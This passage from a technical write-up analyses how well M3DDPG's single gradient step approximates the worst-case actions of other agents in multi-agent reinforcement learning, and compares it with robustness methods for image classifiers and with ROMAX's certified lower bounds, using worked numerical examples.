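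This is the exact minimum of the linear approximation when agent j may move no further than $\alpha_j$. The step size is now a perturbation radius, one for each agent. Li and colleagues report that this rule generally works well, but that training was still unstable in some hard environments. They suspect that the actions are to blame. The images in a classification task all have roughly the same norm, while an agent's action can shrink or grow drastically within one episode, so that even a small fixed step may overwhelm it. Their second remedy scales the step to the action:

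$$\hat\delta_j=-\alpha_j\,\|a_j\|\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}$$

With α = 0.1, the perturbation is now always a tenth as long as the action. The table gives the perturbation's length under each rule for that α.

| Size of gradient | Size of action | Plain gradient | Fixed length | Scaled to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

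In the last row, both the plain step and the fixed one are larger than the action itself, which is the problem Li and colleagues wanted to solve. Their solution, however, gives no perturbation to an agent that stands still, with an action of zero, so no agent trains against an idle opponent that starts to move. Both remedies also take a full-length step where the gradient is almost zero, and its direction there may be mostly noise in the critic.

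### One update in numbers

Suppose agent 1 is in training, agent 2 is its teammate and agent 3 its opponent, and each action is a single number. To keep the arithmetic short, let the critic and its target copy both be

$$Q_1=10+2a_1-2a_1^2+2(1+a_1)\,a_2-2(1+2a_1)\,a_3$$

in the current situation and in the next. The formula is invented. In it, agent 1 gains when $a_2$ rises and loses when $a_3$ rises, and both effects grow with its own push. The example uses the fixed-length rule with a step size of 0.01 for the teammate and 0.1 for the opponent.

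**The target.** The record has a reward of 1, and in the next situation the target actors choose $a_1'=0.5$, $a_2'=0.5$ and $a_3'=0.25$. Without perturbations Q is 11, so with γ = 0.95 MADDPG's target is

$$y_1=1+0.95\times 11=11.45$$

The gradient is 3 for the teammate's action and −4 for the opponent's. Lowering Q therefore means moving $a_2'$ down by 0.01, to 0.49, and $a_3'$ up by 0.1, to 0.35. The first change costs 0.03 and the second 0.40, which leaves Q at 10.57, and M3DDPG's target is

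$$y_1=1+0.95\times 10.57\approx 11.04$$

If the agents' stored actions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the critic's current estimate is 10.88. MADDPG raises it towards 11.45 and M3DDPG towards 11.04.

With the same two step sizes, the target here is 9.84 under the plain gradient and 11.34 under the rule scaled to the action. Because this difference is large, readers need to know which rule a value of α belongs to in order to interpret it.

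The 0.43 loss accumulates over time because each target relies on a critic that has itself learned from perturbed targets. If each of the 24 remaining steps in a 25-step game added the same 0.43 loss, the discounted sum would be about 5.8, around half the original estimate of 11. If every possible next situation lost the same 5.8 points, though, agent 1's best action would stay the same. The perturbed target affects the policy only because the loss is larger in some situations than in others, and the agent learns to avoid those situations.

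**The actor.** Let agent 1's actor now output 0.45 for the stored observation. The others' stored actions are 0.4 and 0.2. The slope of Q in agent 1's own action is

$$\frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial a_1}=2-4a_1+2a_2-4a_3$$

With the stored actions, the slope is 0.2, so MADDPG raises the push. M3DDPG first shifts the teammate's action to 0.39 and the opponent's to 0.30. The slope is then −0.22, so M3DDPG lowers the push. If the same record came up repeatedly, MADDPG would converge to a push of 0.5 and M3DDPG to about 0.4.

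Suppose the actor is a single weight of 0.3 multiplied by an observation of 1.5. The gradient for the weight is 1.5 times the slope, which is 0.3 under MADDPG and −0.33 under M3DDPG. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient ascent raises the weight to 0.303 under MADDPG and lowers it to 0.2967 under M3DDPG. A real update averages the gradient over the whole batch.

The reversal comes from the terms in which $a_1$ multiplies another agent's action. Without these terms, the perturbations would still lower Q, but they wouldn't change its slope in $a_1$, so the actor's update would be the same as MADDPG's. Within a single step, M3DDPG therefore changes what an agent does only where the value of its action depends on the other agents' simultaneous actions.

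### Step sizes and action formats in practice

Li and colleagues chose α by a grid search over 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They don't report which value they selected for each task, or which of the three rules they used. They also give no figures for their observation that smaller perturbations of teammates improved the policies. Public code for M3DDPG has separate perturbation rates for competitors and collaborators.

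Later papers that use M3DDPG as a baseline set quite different step sizes. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) uses a new PyTorch implementation, since the original was in TensorFlow, and tunes the step size between 0.00001 and 0.01. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) uses 0.1 in a toy game and 0.01 in SMAC, a benchmark of team combat in StarCraft. These were the largest values that still allowed full cooperation. With larger ones, M3DDPG failed to converge in fully cooperative tasks, which the paper attributes to perturbing every agent's actions directly.

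That failure fits the objective, which treats teammates as hostile, because every other agent in a fully cooperative task is a teammate. It also leaves little room for tuning. Under the fixed-length rule, a step of 0.00001 makes M3DDPG practically the same as MADDPG, so a poor result for "M3DDPG" at that setting would be almost no evidence about minimax training.

*SAJA* (2025), which studies attacks on multi-agent systems, changes the algorithm. It uses one critic that outputs a Q value for every agent, and it computes the target by applying a single perturbation to the joint action, at a rate of 0.001. In Li and colleagues' version, each agent gets its own worst case, and its own next action stays unchanged. A single joint perturbation shifts that action too, and it can't be the worst case for two opponents at once, since what hurts one often helps the other. The actor's update in *SAJA*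 is closer to the original because it perturbs the joint action and then puts agent i's new action back in its place. In the example, moving each of the other two agents' actions by a fixed-length step of 0.001 would lower the target only from 11.45 to 11.44.

M3DDPG's formulas assume that an action is a list of numbers that can change freely. In the particle environments, however, the actors in OpenAI's MADDPG code choose from a discrete set of actions. The code for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Effective Coverage Control with Connectivity Constraints*, which builds on OpenAI's, shows how they do this. The actor outputs a score for each option, the program adds random noise to the scores, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. A mobile agent has five options, one for pushing in each of four directions and one for not pushing, and the environment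 uses the weights as the strengths of the pushes.

Adding a perturbation to these weights can produce a list that no actor could output. For example, if the weights are 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, a step of length 0.1 that lowers all five equally reduces each by about 0.045. The last weight becomes negative and the sum drops to 0.78. Li and colleagues' formulas don't convert the result back to a valid action.

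In this case the perturbation wouldn't change the agent's movement, because the game subtracts opposite pushes from each other and an equal change to all five entries cancels out. The critic may still assign the shifted list a lower Q. Every action in its training data sums to 1, so the data doesn't determine how Q should vary when the sum changes. Part of a perturbation can therefore change the critic's estimate without affecting the game. Subtracting the average of the gradient's five entries from each of them before taking the step would keep the sum at 1, though it wouldn't prevent negative weights.

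The softmax also makes it mostly unnecessary to scale the step to the action. Five positive weights that sum to 1 have a norm between about 0.45 and 1, so the scaled step varies by at most a factor of about 2.2. Li and colleagues' worry about drastically changing norms would apply to actors that output unrestricted pushes.

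## How close does one gradient step come to the true worst case?

M3DDPG's one-step perturbation would find the worst case exactly if Q were a linear function of the other agents' actions. Because Q is a neural network, the step can fall short, overshoot or go in the wrong direction. The error depends mainly on how fast Q's gradient changes within the perturbation radius.

### A bound on the error

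Hold the situation and agent i's own action fixed, and let Q(a) be the critic's output as a function of the other agents' actions a. Let g be its gradient at the unperturbed actions. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, so that moving the actions by a distance d changes it by at most Ld. A standard result in calculus then limits the error of the linear approximation:

$$\big|Q(a+\delta)-Q(a)-g\cdot\delta\big|\;\le\;\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

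The fixed-length step $\hat\delta=-\varepsilon g/\|g\|$ lowers the linear approximation by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, and no other move within the radius lowers it further. Therefore

$$Q(a+\hat\delta)\;\le\;Q(a)-\varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac{L}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}Q(a+\delta)\;\ge\;Q(a)-\varepsilon\|g\|-\tfrac{L}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

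$$0\;\le\;Q(a+\hat\delta)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}Q(a+\delta)\;\le\;L\varepsilon^2$$

With several other agents, each with its own radius $\varepsilon_j$, the linear approximation has a separate term for each agent, so the agents' individual steps together minimize it. The squared length of the joint move is the sum of the squared radii, so the gap is at most $L\sum_{j\ne i}\varepsilon_j^2$. $L$ has to account for joint moves, including harm that arises only when two agents move together.

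Halving ε halves the predicted drop in Q but quarters the possible error, so smaller steps are more accurate relative to the drop. If the gradient has size 2 and L is 10, a step of 0.1 has a predicted drop of 0.2 and leaves Q at most 0.1 above the minimum. A step of 0.5 has a predicted drop of 1 but could leave Q as much as 2.5 above the minimum. The first inequality guarantees that the step lowers Q only if $\|g\|$ is larger than Lε/2.

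In general, no multiple of ε² smaller than Lε² bounds the gap. If Q curves upwards along the gradient and downwards at right angles to it, the gap can get arbitrarily close to Lε² as the gradient approaches zero.

### Critics whose slope jumps

The bound fails for critics built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. ROMAX assumes a critic of this kind. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece but jumps at the border between two, where no finite L can bound how fast the slope changes.

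A weaker bound still holds. If the gradient anywhere within the radius differs from g by at most J, the gap is at most 2Jε. The trouble is that J need not shrink as ε does. Consider a single opponent whose action is one number, currently 0, and the critic

$$Q(a)=0.1a-10\max(0,\,a-0.01)$$

The slope of Q at a = 0 is 0.1, so a gradient step of length 0.1 moves left to a = −0.1 and lowers Q to −0.01. To the right, Q falls steeply once a passes 0.01, reaching −0.89 at a = 0.1. The step achieves about 1% of the largest possible reduction in Q. With a radius below 0.01, it would have reached the true worst case, because the whole range would have been inside one linear piece.

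Two findings from image classifiers bear on this question. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its single-step perturbation usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the gradient's direction crosses more borders between pieces than a random direction does. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the linear approximation improves in ReLU networks as the perturbation gets shorter. The many small jumps in the gradient at these borders probably add up to something like smooth curvature, in which case Lε² is still a fair guide to how the error grows, though no longer a guarantee.

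### A step that helps the agent it should hurt

For a smooth example, let the opponent's action again be 0 and let

$$Q(a)=0.1a-a^3$$

The slope of Q at 0 is 0.1, so the step goes left, to −ε. That direction is correct near 0, but further out the cubic term dominates, and Q rises as the action moves left and falls as it moves right. The table compares this single step with many small downhill steps from the same starting point, where Q is 0.

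| ε | One step | Many small steps | True minimum | Bound on the one-step error, Lε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.009 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | −0.009 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.012 | −0.075 | 0.75 |

At ε = 0.1 the one-step perturbation finds the true minimum. At 0.25 it overshoots a dip at a = −0.18, and smaller steps would fix that. At 0.5 it lands *above* the starting value, so the supposedly worst action is better for agent i than no perturbation. The true minimum is then on the other side, at a = 0.5. Small steps stop in the dip and never get there. They would find it from any starting point to the right of 0.18, so if each search starts at a random point in the range, it has about a 32% chance of success, and the best of five searches has about an 85% chance. (The last column also shows how loose the bound can be, since the actual error at ε = 0.5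 is 0.15.)

Learned critics sometimes have shapes like this. *Zeroth-Order Supervised Policy Improvement* (2020) plots the critics of TD3, a successor of DDPG, in a pendulum task with a one-dimensional action. These critics were never convex, and in many states the local gradient could be misleading. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) shows critics with several separate peaks in control tasks where some ranges of action are unsafe. These are single-agent critics, and the plots vary the agent's own action. A centralized critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs in the same way, but how strongly it curves with respect to them depends on the game. For example, if a collision happens only when a predator pushes hard enough, the prey's Q would drop sharply at that threshold.

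### Teammates near a peak and opponents near a trough

The gradient is least useful where training has gone well. This claim comes from the derivation below, since neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report how large the gradients for teammates and opponents were.

If agents i and j share a reward, their critics estimate the same return, and training moves agent j's actor towards the action with the highest Q. At the peak of a smooth function the gradient is zero. What remains is the curvature:

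$$Q(a^*+\delta)\;\approx\;Q(a^*)-\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here a* is the teammates' best joint action, and the matrix H describes how sharply Q curves downward from it in each direction. The worst loss within radius ε is $\tfrac12h_{\max}\varepsilon^2$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature.

Near a maximum of Q, where the gradient g is close to zero, the plain step −αg barely changes the action, while the fixed-length step moves it the full distance ε in a direction that may be mostly noise. Suppose Q has curvature of magnitude 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. With ε = 0.1, a move in the first direction lowers Q by 0.05, while a move in the second lowers it by 0.0005.

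With two teammates, the direction can matter even more. Suppose agents 2 and 3 must push equally hard, so that agent 1's critic is $10-50(a_2-a_3)^2$. When their actions match, both gradients are zero. Deviations of 0.1 in opposite directions then lower Q by 2, while deviations of 0.1 in the same direction leave it unchanged. A search that picks each sign at random finds the worst case half the time.

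An opponent with exactly opposite rewards has learned to lower agent i's Q, so its action sits near a local minimum of that Q. If that minimum is the lowest point within the radius, the action needs no perturbation. The plain step barely moves it, which is correct. The fixed-length step pushes the opponent off its best action and raises Q, by 0.05 for a curvature of 10 and a radius of 0.1. M3DDPG's target is then higher than MADDPG's, and the agent trains against a weaker opponent than the one it has.

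In practice, the gradients won't vanish completely. An actor sees only its own observation, so at best it can choose an action that is good on average over everything it can't see, while the critic's gradient is for one particular situation. Each agent's critic also has its own errors, and M3DDPG trains a teammate's actor against shifted actions, which moves its preferred action a little. If a teammate's action is off the peak, the step moves it further away and leans towards the direction in which Q falls fastest, as a worst-case search should. In a ReLU critic, peaks occur where linear pieces meet, so the slope there may be far from zero, but its direction depends on which piece the action lies in.

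The problem of a near-zero gradient should be greatest in the critic's target, because the stored actions used in the actor's update are often some distance from any peak or trough. Jain and colleagues find that actors trained by gradient ascent can stop at a local peak well below the best one, and the problem remains there because the gradient is also zero.

*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) adds a perturbation along the direction of strongest curvature at points where the gradient vanishes. This would take little compute for a critic, because the other agents' actions are only a handful of numbers. But a ReLU network's second derivative is zero within each linear region, so the curvature would have to be estimated by comparing Q at points some distance apart.

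### Actions at the edge of their range

An actor can also settle at the limit of its action range, for instance by pushing as hard as the game allows. A teammate does this if Q would keep rising beyond the limit. The gradient there is nonzero, and the step that lowers Q points back into the permitted range, so this is an easy case for the one-step perturbation.

For an opponent with opposite rewards, the gradient step points outside the range of valid actions. Clipping the result back into that range undoes the perturbation, which is correct when only nearby actions are considered. Without clipping, the critic evaluates an action that no opponent could take.

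Clipping makes the perturbation weaker than it could be when only part of the action is at its limit. Suppose an opponent's action is (1, 0), each component can be at most 1, and Q's gradient is (−3, 1). The step of length 0.1 that lowers Q fastest is about (0.095, −0.032). The first component can't rise, so clipping leaves (0, −0.032), which lowers the linear approximation by 0.032. The valid step (0, −0.1) would have lowered it by 0.1. The Lε² bound therefore holds at an edge only if the step minimizes the linear approximation among steps that keep the action valid.

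### Too optimistic about the worst case

A gradient search may miss the worst actions, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum, whether it takes one step or twenty. A guaranteed lower bound requires another method, such as the convex relaxation in ROMAX.

Sun and colleagues point out that raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the minimum underneath it. An extension of the cubic example shows that it can even lower it. Let agent i's own action c, between 0 and 1, scale the cubic term:

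$$Q(a,c)=0.1a-c\,a^3$$

The opponent's action is still a = 0, and ε is 0.5. Q's slope in a at that point is 0.1 for every c, so the one-step perturbation always goes to a = −0.5. Q rises with c there, so M3DDPG's update increases c until it reaches 1. For an agent that starts at c = 0, training worsens the true worst case from −0.05 to −0.075, although the value it maximizes rises from −0.05 to +0.075. An exact search would have led to c ≈ 0.53 and a worst case of −0.017. MADDPG's update would have left c unchanged because it evaluates Q at a = 0.

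The optimism also builds up through the critic's targets. If the search misses the minimum by at most η in every situation, each target is too high by at most γη, and the next targets inherit the error. Should training settle down, the critic's value exceeds the exact worst-case value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 19η for γ = 0.95. Small misses can thus become large ones, though this is the most that can happen, and in practice the step will often be much closer than the bound.

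Missing the true worst case does not make M3DDPG optimistic about the return the agent will get with its usual partners, because its target is still below MADDPG's wherever the gradient step lowers Q.

### Search error and critic error

So far Q has meant the critic's output, as though that were the truth. The critic is itself an estimate, and its mistakes are a separate source of error. With $Q^M$ for the exact worst-case value under the same radius, the total error is

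$$Q(a+\hat\delta)-\min Q^M=\big[Q(a+\hat\delta)-\min Q\big]+\big[\min Q-\min Q^M\big]$$

where each minimum is over the actions within the radius. The first bracket is the search error, which is never negative. The second is the critic error, which can have either sign.

A better search removes only the search error, and it can make the critic error more harmful because it tends to select actions whose values the critic underestimates. If 100 candidate actions have the same true value and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is on average about 2.5 below the true value. The effect is weaker within a small radius, where neighbouring actions have similar errors, but ten gradient steps could still give a less accurate target than one.

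Critic error can weaken attacks on trained agents, because some of these attacks use a critic to choose a small change to the agent's observation that leads it to a bad action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) reports that the attack fails if the critic's Q-function is poorly learned. Training a separate critic for the finished policy, with an added term that keeps the critic stable under small perturbations, sometimes made the attack much stronger. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) makes a similar repair for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, by retraining the critic on data that the policy collects. The critic was the weak point in both cases, since changing it brought the improvement.

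An ablation in *SAJA* comes closer to M3DDPG's setting, with teams of predators. The attack takes 20 gradient steps and perturbs both observations and actions. One version follows the critic almost exclusively, while another almost ignores it and pushes the agents' actions away from their original values. The second version did more damage in 10 of 15 settings, including all three with M3DDPG-trained predators, where team rewards were 129 to 131, compared with 129 to 134 under the critic-guided version. Most of the differences are small relative to the variation between episodes. The paper attributes the result to inaccurate critics, but the attacked predators are teammates whose actors are trained to maximize the same Q that the attack tries to lower. A vanishing gradient at the peak of Q would produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

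### Single-step training of image classifiers

The one-step idea has a much longer record in image classification, and a mixed one. The method behind M3DDPG's step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss:

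$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

J is the loss for image x with correct label y, and θ are the classifier's weights. This step is the best one for a linear function when ε limits each pixel separately. M3DDPG instead divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

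Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small input perturbations because they behave almost linearly. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, their single gradient step finds the exact worst-case perturbation of a given size. It raised one such model's error rate on images of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Training a larger network on perturbed images cut its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the test used the same single-step attack as training, so the result couldn't show whether a better search would still find perturbations that fool the network.

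One gradient step often comes close to the true worst case. The usual better search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and returns to the permitted range after each. In a run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked both PGD and the single-step attack, FGSM, during single-step training. For about 23 passes through the data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then, within one pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. This failure, in which the classifier learns to resist only the single-step attack, is known as catastrophic overfitting.

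The gradient stopped being informative at the same moment. The average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two were almost at right angles. Gradient masking is when a network resists an attack only because its gradients have become useless to the attacker.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two of these snapshots, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Moving from robust weights to collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so the loss provided almost no signal for reversing the collapse. Even a few extra attack steps may fail to reveal the collapse, since the collapsed network scored 86% under a three-step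 attack.

### More steps, or better single steps

Training against PGD, the obvious remedy, largely avoids the collapse, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD still suffers it at large radii. PGD is also not guaranteed to find the worst case. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) acknowledges that it reaches only local maxima of the loss. Danskin's theorem, which justifies the method, requires the exact maximum. With a local maximum, the theorem shows only that the update helps against an attacker confined to a smaller region where that maximum is the worst case.

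Each extra step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, but total running time grows less than proportionally with the number of steps. In Pan's comparison, PGD training took about two hours, while the strongest of the usual single-step methods took 0.7 to 0.8 hours.

A single step can be enough if the radius is small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found almost no difference between training methods on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 6/255 of the pixel range. At 8/255, shortening the training step to 7/255 raised accuracy under a strong attack from 36% to 45%. Starting the step from a random point, a popular fix, gave the same improvement. They concluded that the random start helps mainly by making perturbations shorter. For larger radii they added a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned, which prevented the collapse but made training three times slower.

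Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, put part of the blame on always using the same step length. One of their collapsed classifiers withstood single steps of 6/255 but failed against steps of 2/255, having learned to do well at particular distances. Their method varies the length and lengthens or shortens it according to how much the loss bends. To measure this, they compare the gradient before the step with the gradient after it, and ordinary training computes nearly all of both anyway. For a short step of length α in direction v,

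$$1-\cos\big(g_{\text{before}},g_{\text{after}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g_{\text{before}}\|^2}$$

where H is now the loss's matrix of second derivatives and ⊥ marks the part of Hv at right angles to the gradient. In one run the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the two attacks' accuracies visibly separated.

With such repairs, single-step training nearly matches PGD training in robustness. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong suite of attacks is 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights and 37.28% for unmodified FGSM training. It takes 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training.

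### From classifiers to critics

The same geometry applies here, because a single step is accurate for any function whose gradient barely changes within the radius. Comparing the gradients before and after the step also carries over. The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, since M3DDPG's actor update already backpropagates through the critic at the shifted actions. In the cubic example, the slope after the step is still positive at ε = 0.1 but negative at 0.25 and 0.5, which correctly indicates overshoot. However, the comparison doesn't detect harm in other directions. In the ReLU example, the slope is the same before and after the step, but 99% of the harm is in the opposite direction.

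Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument carries over less well to actions because it relies on having many inputs. If the loss has an average slope of 1 in each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changing them all by 0.01 in the directions that increase the loss adds about 31. With the same slope and change, the ten numbers describing two other agents' actions would add 0.1. A perturbation of actions must therefore be larger relative to the slopes to matter, and with larger perturbations, curvature makes a single gradient step a poor approximation of the worst case.

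The fewer the inputs, the more important it is to compare gradient steps with random noise. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, training with random noise instead of gradient steps was nearly useless, leaving an error of 86.2% on perturbed images. The average absolute cosine between a random direction and the gradient is only 0.014 in 3,072 dimensions, but it rises to 0.26 in ten dimensions and 0.64 in two. Random changes to other agents' actions might therefore have much of the effect of M3DDPG's steps. Li and colleagues compared M3DDPG with MADDPG but not with MADDPG plus random noise of the same size, so their results don't isolate the effect of the gradient's direction.

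Whether catastrophic overfitting happens in M3DDPG is untested, and the mechanism would have to be different. In adversarial training on images, the weights that determine the gradient are also trained to withstand the attack, so training can distort the loss surface until the one-step attack fails. M3DDPG's critic is trained only to fit its targets, so its training doesn't reward making the attack fail. The actor, however, is trained to do well under the attack. It can't change Q, but it can learn to choose actions at which the one-step perturbation misses the worst case, as the agent in the example did by raising c. Using a small network doesn't by itself prevent catastrophic overfitting, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single layer of four filters.

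It is also unknown how a better search would affect the trained policies. Li and colleagues left the question to future work, and Sun and colleagues dismissed repeated steps as too computationally demanding. Taking ten steps for each of an update's two perturbations would require 20 gradients instead of 2. The extra gradients would take much less computation here than in an image classifier with millions of weights, because Sun and colleagues' critics have only 64 units per layer. The time spent simulating the game wouldn't grow.

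Measuring the search error alone would take even less compute, because it requires no retraining. In the version of predator-prey that *SAJA* uses, an action is two numbers, so a 21 by 21 grid would cover one other agent's deviations with 441 evaluations of the critic. Comparing the lowest value on the grid with the value a single gradient step reaches would show how much of the worst case the step had found.

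## Can the worst case be bounded instead of guessed?

ROMAX computes a lower bound on Q that holds whatever the other agents do within the perturbation radius, whereas a gradient search gives only an upper bound on the lowest Q. Sun and colleagues took ROMAX's technique from image classification, where researchers use it to produce certificates, which are proofs that no small change to a picture alters the predicted label.

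Computing the minimum exactly would be better, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponentially long. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that an exact solver can need several hours for one input to a network of 300 units. ROMAX needs thousands of these minima per update, so it uses a lower bound instead.

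### Bounds on each unit

The cheapest bound comes from following intervals through the network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs h = max(0, z). Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in intervals with centres c and half-widths r. Then the sums z lie in intervals with

$$c_z=Wc+b,\qquad r_z=|W|\,r$$

where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constants that the layer adds. If z lies between ℓ and u, the unit's output lies between max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u), and the calculation moves on to the next layer.

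If ε limits each component of an action separately, the other agents' actions enter a centralized critic with half-width ε. The situation and agent i's own action are fixed, so they start with half-width zero. The lower end of the final interval is a guaranteed lower bound on Q. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the computation takes about two forward passes through the network.

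Interval propagation is fast because it ignores how units depend on one another. If two units both respond to a change in the same opponent's action, each gets its own interval, and the next layer combines the worst end of one with the worst end of the other, even if no single change could produce both.

### The triangle and the linear program

Convex relaxation keeps track of those dependencies. Sun and colleagues take their version from Wong and Kolter (2017), who used it in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* to train classifiers with guaranteed robustness. Ehlers had already used the same relaxation of single units as a step in an exact verification method. If a unit's input z is certain to be positive, the unit outputs z, and if z is certain to be negative, it outputs 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If ℓ is negative and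 u positive, the graph of the unit is a bent line, and three inequalities enclose it in a triangle:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

Replacing every uncertain unit by its triangle gives the relaxed problem. For a critic with K layers it is

$$\underline{Q}_i(x,a_i)=\min\;\;W^Kh^{K-1}+b^K$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z^k=W^kh^{k-1}+b^k,\quad (z^k,h^k)\text{ in its triangles},\quad \|a_{-i}-\mu_{-i}(o_{-i})\|\le\varepsilon$$

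where $h^0$ is the critic's input, and the minimum runs over the other agents' actions and all the values inside the network. Objective and constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The real network satisfies every constraint. The minimum of the relaxed problem therefore can't lie above the minimum of Q.

Wong and Kolter consider it impractical to solve such a linear program for every training example. ROMAX would have the same difficulty, because each of the 1,024 records in a batch needs one bound for the critic's target and another for the actor. Updating the four agents of predator-prey once would therefore take 8,192 linear programs. Sun and colleagues state their method as a linear program but compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a software library that uses faster approximations.

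### CROWN-IBP and the mixture in ROMAX

The faster approximations replace the triangle's two lower sides with a single line, h ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1, so each unit is bounded by one line below and one above. The algorithm works backwards from the output, substituting the lower line where a unit's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the other agents' actions that never exceeds Q, and its minimum within the radius can be computed in one line of arithmetic.

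Wong and Kolter give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, a later method, sets the lower line's slope, α, to 1 if u is larger than |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise, which makes the enclosed area as small as possible. Both methods need ℓ and u for every unit before they can draw the lines. CROWN gets them by running a separate backward pass for each unit. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) take them from interval propagation instead and call the combination CROWN-IBP. It needs one backward pass per network output, so a critic, which has a single output, needs only one.

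ROMAX uses a weighted average of the two bounds:

$$\underline{Q}_i=\beta\,\underline{Q}_{i,\text{IBP}}+(1-\beta)\,\underline{Q}_{i,\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. Sun and colleagues list 0.9 as the smallest value of β, so the plain interval bound makes up at least 90% of the mixture. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, however, β is the weight of the CROWN-IBP bound. If ROMAX's code follows that convention, the CROWN-IBP bound makes up at least 90% instead.

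The computation adds little time. An iteration of ROMAX took 1.08 times as long as one of MADDPG, averaged over several seeds. Gowal and colleagues trained a small classifier at 1.5 seconds per pass through the data without any bounds, 3.5 seconds with interval propagation, 8.5 seconds with seven-step gradient attacks and two minutes with Wong and Kolter's method. ROMAX's increase is probably smaller because its critics are tiny and much of each iteration is spent running the game. The factor of 1.08 applies only to the fast mixture, not to the linear program.

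### A critic with two units

A critic small enough to work by hand shows how far apart these bounds can be. Let a be an opponent's action and

$$Q(a)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+0.1)$$

The opponent's actor outputs a = 0.02, and the radius is 0.1, so a can be anything from −0.08 to 0.12. Q is −(a + 0.1) when a is below zero and a − 0.1 when a is above zero, so its minimum is at the corner, a = 0. The slope at the starting point is 2 − 1 = 1, so a gradient step of length 0.1 moves a left past the corner to −0.08, where Q is higher than at the start.

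For the bounds, write $h_1$ for the output of ReLU(a) and $h_2$ for that of ReLU(a + 0.1). The input of the latter lies between 0.02 and 0.22. It is always positive, so $h_2$ = a + 0.1 exactly. The input of the former lies between −0.08 and 0.12, so $h_1$ needs a triangle:

$$h_1\ge0,\qquad h_1\ge a,\qquad h_1\le0.6\,(a+0.08)$$

Because $h_1$ has a positive weight in Q, only the lower sides matter.

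| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2(0.02) − 0.12 | −0.08 |
| One gradient step, to a = −0.08 | 2(0) − 0.02 | −0.02 |
| True minimum, at a = 0 | 2(0) − 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Triangle | minimum of 2 max(0, a) − (a + 0.1), at a = 0 | −0.10 |
| Lower line with the upper line's slope, 0.6 | 1.2a − (a + 0.1), at a = −0.08 | −0.116 |
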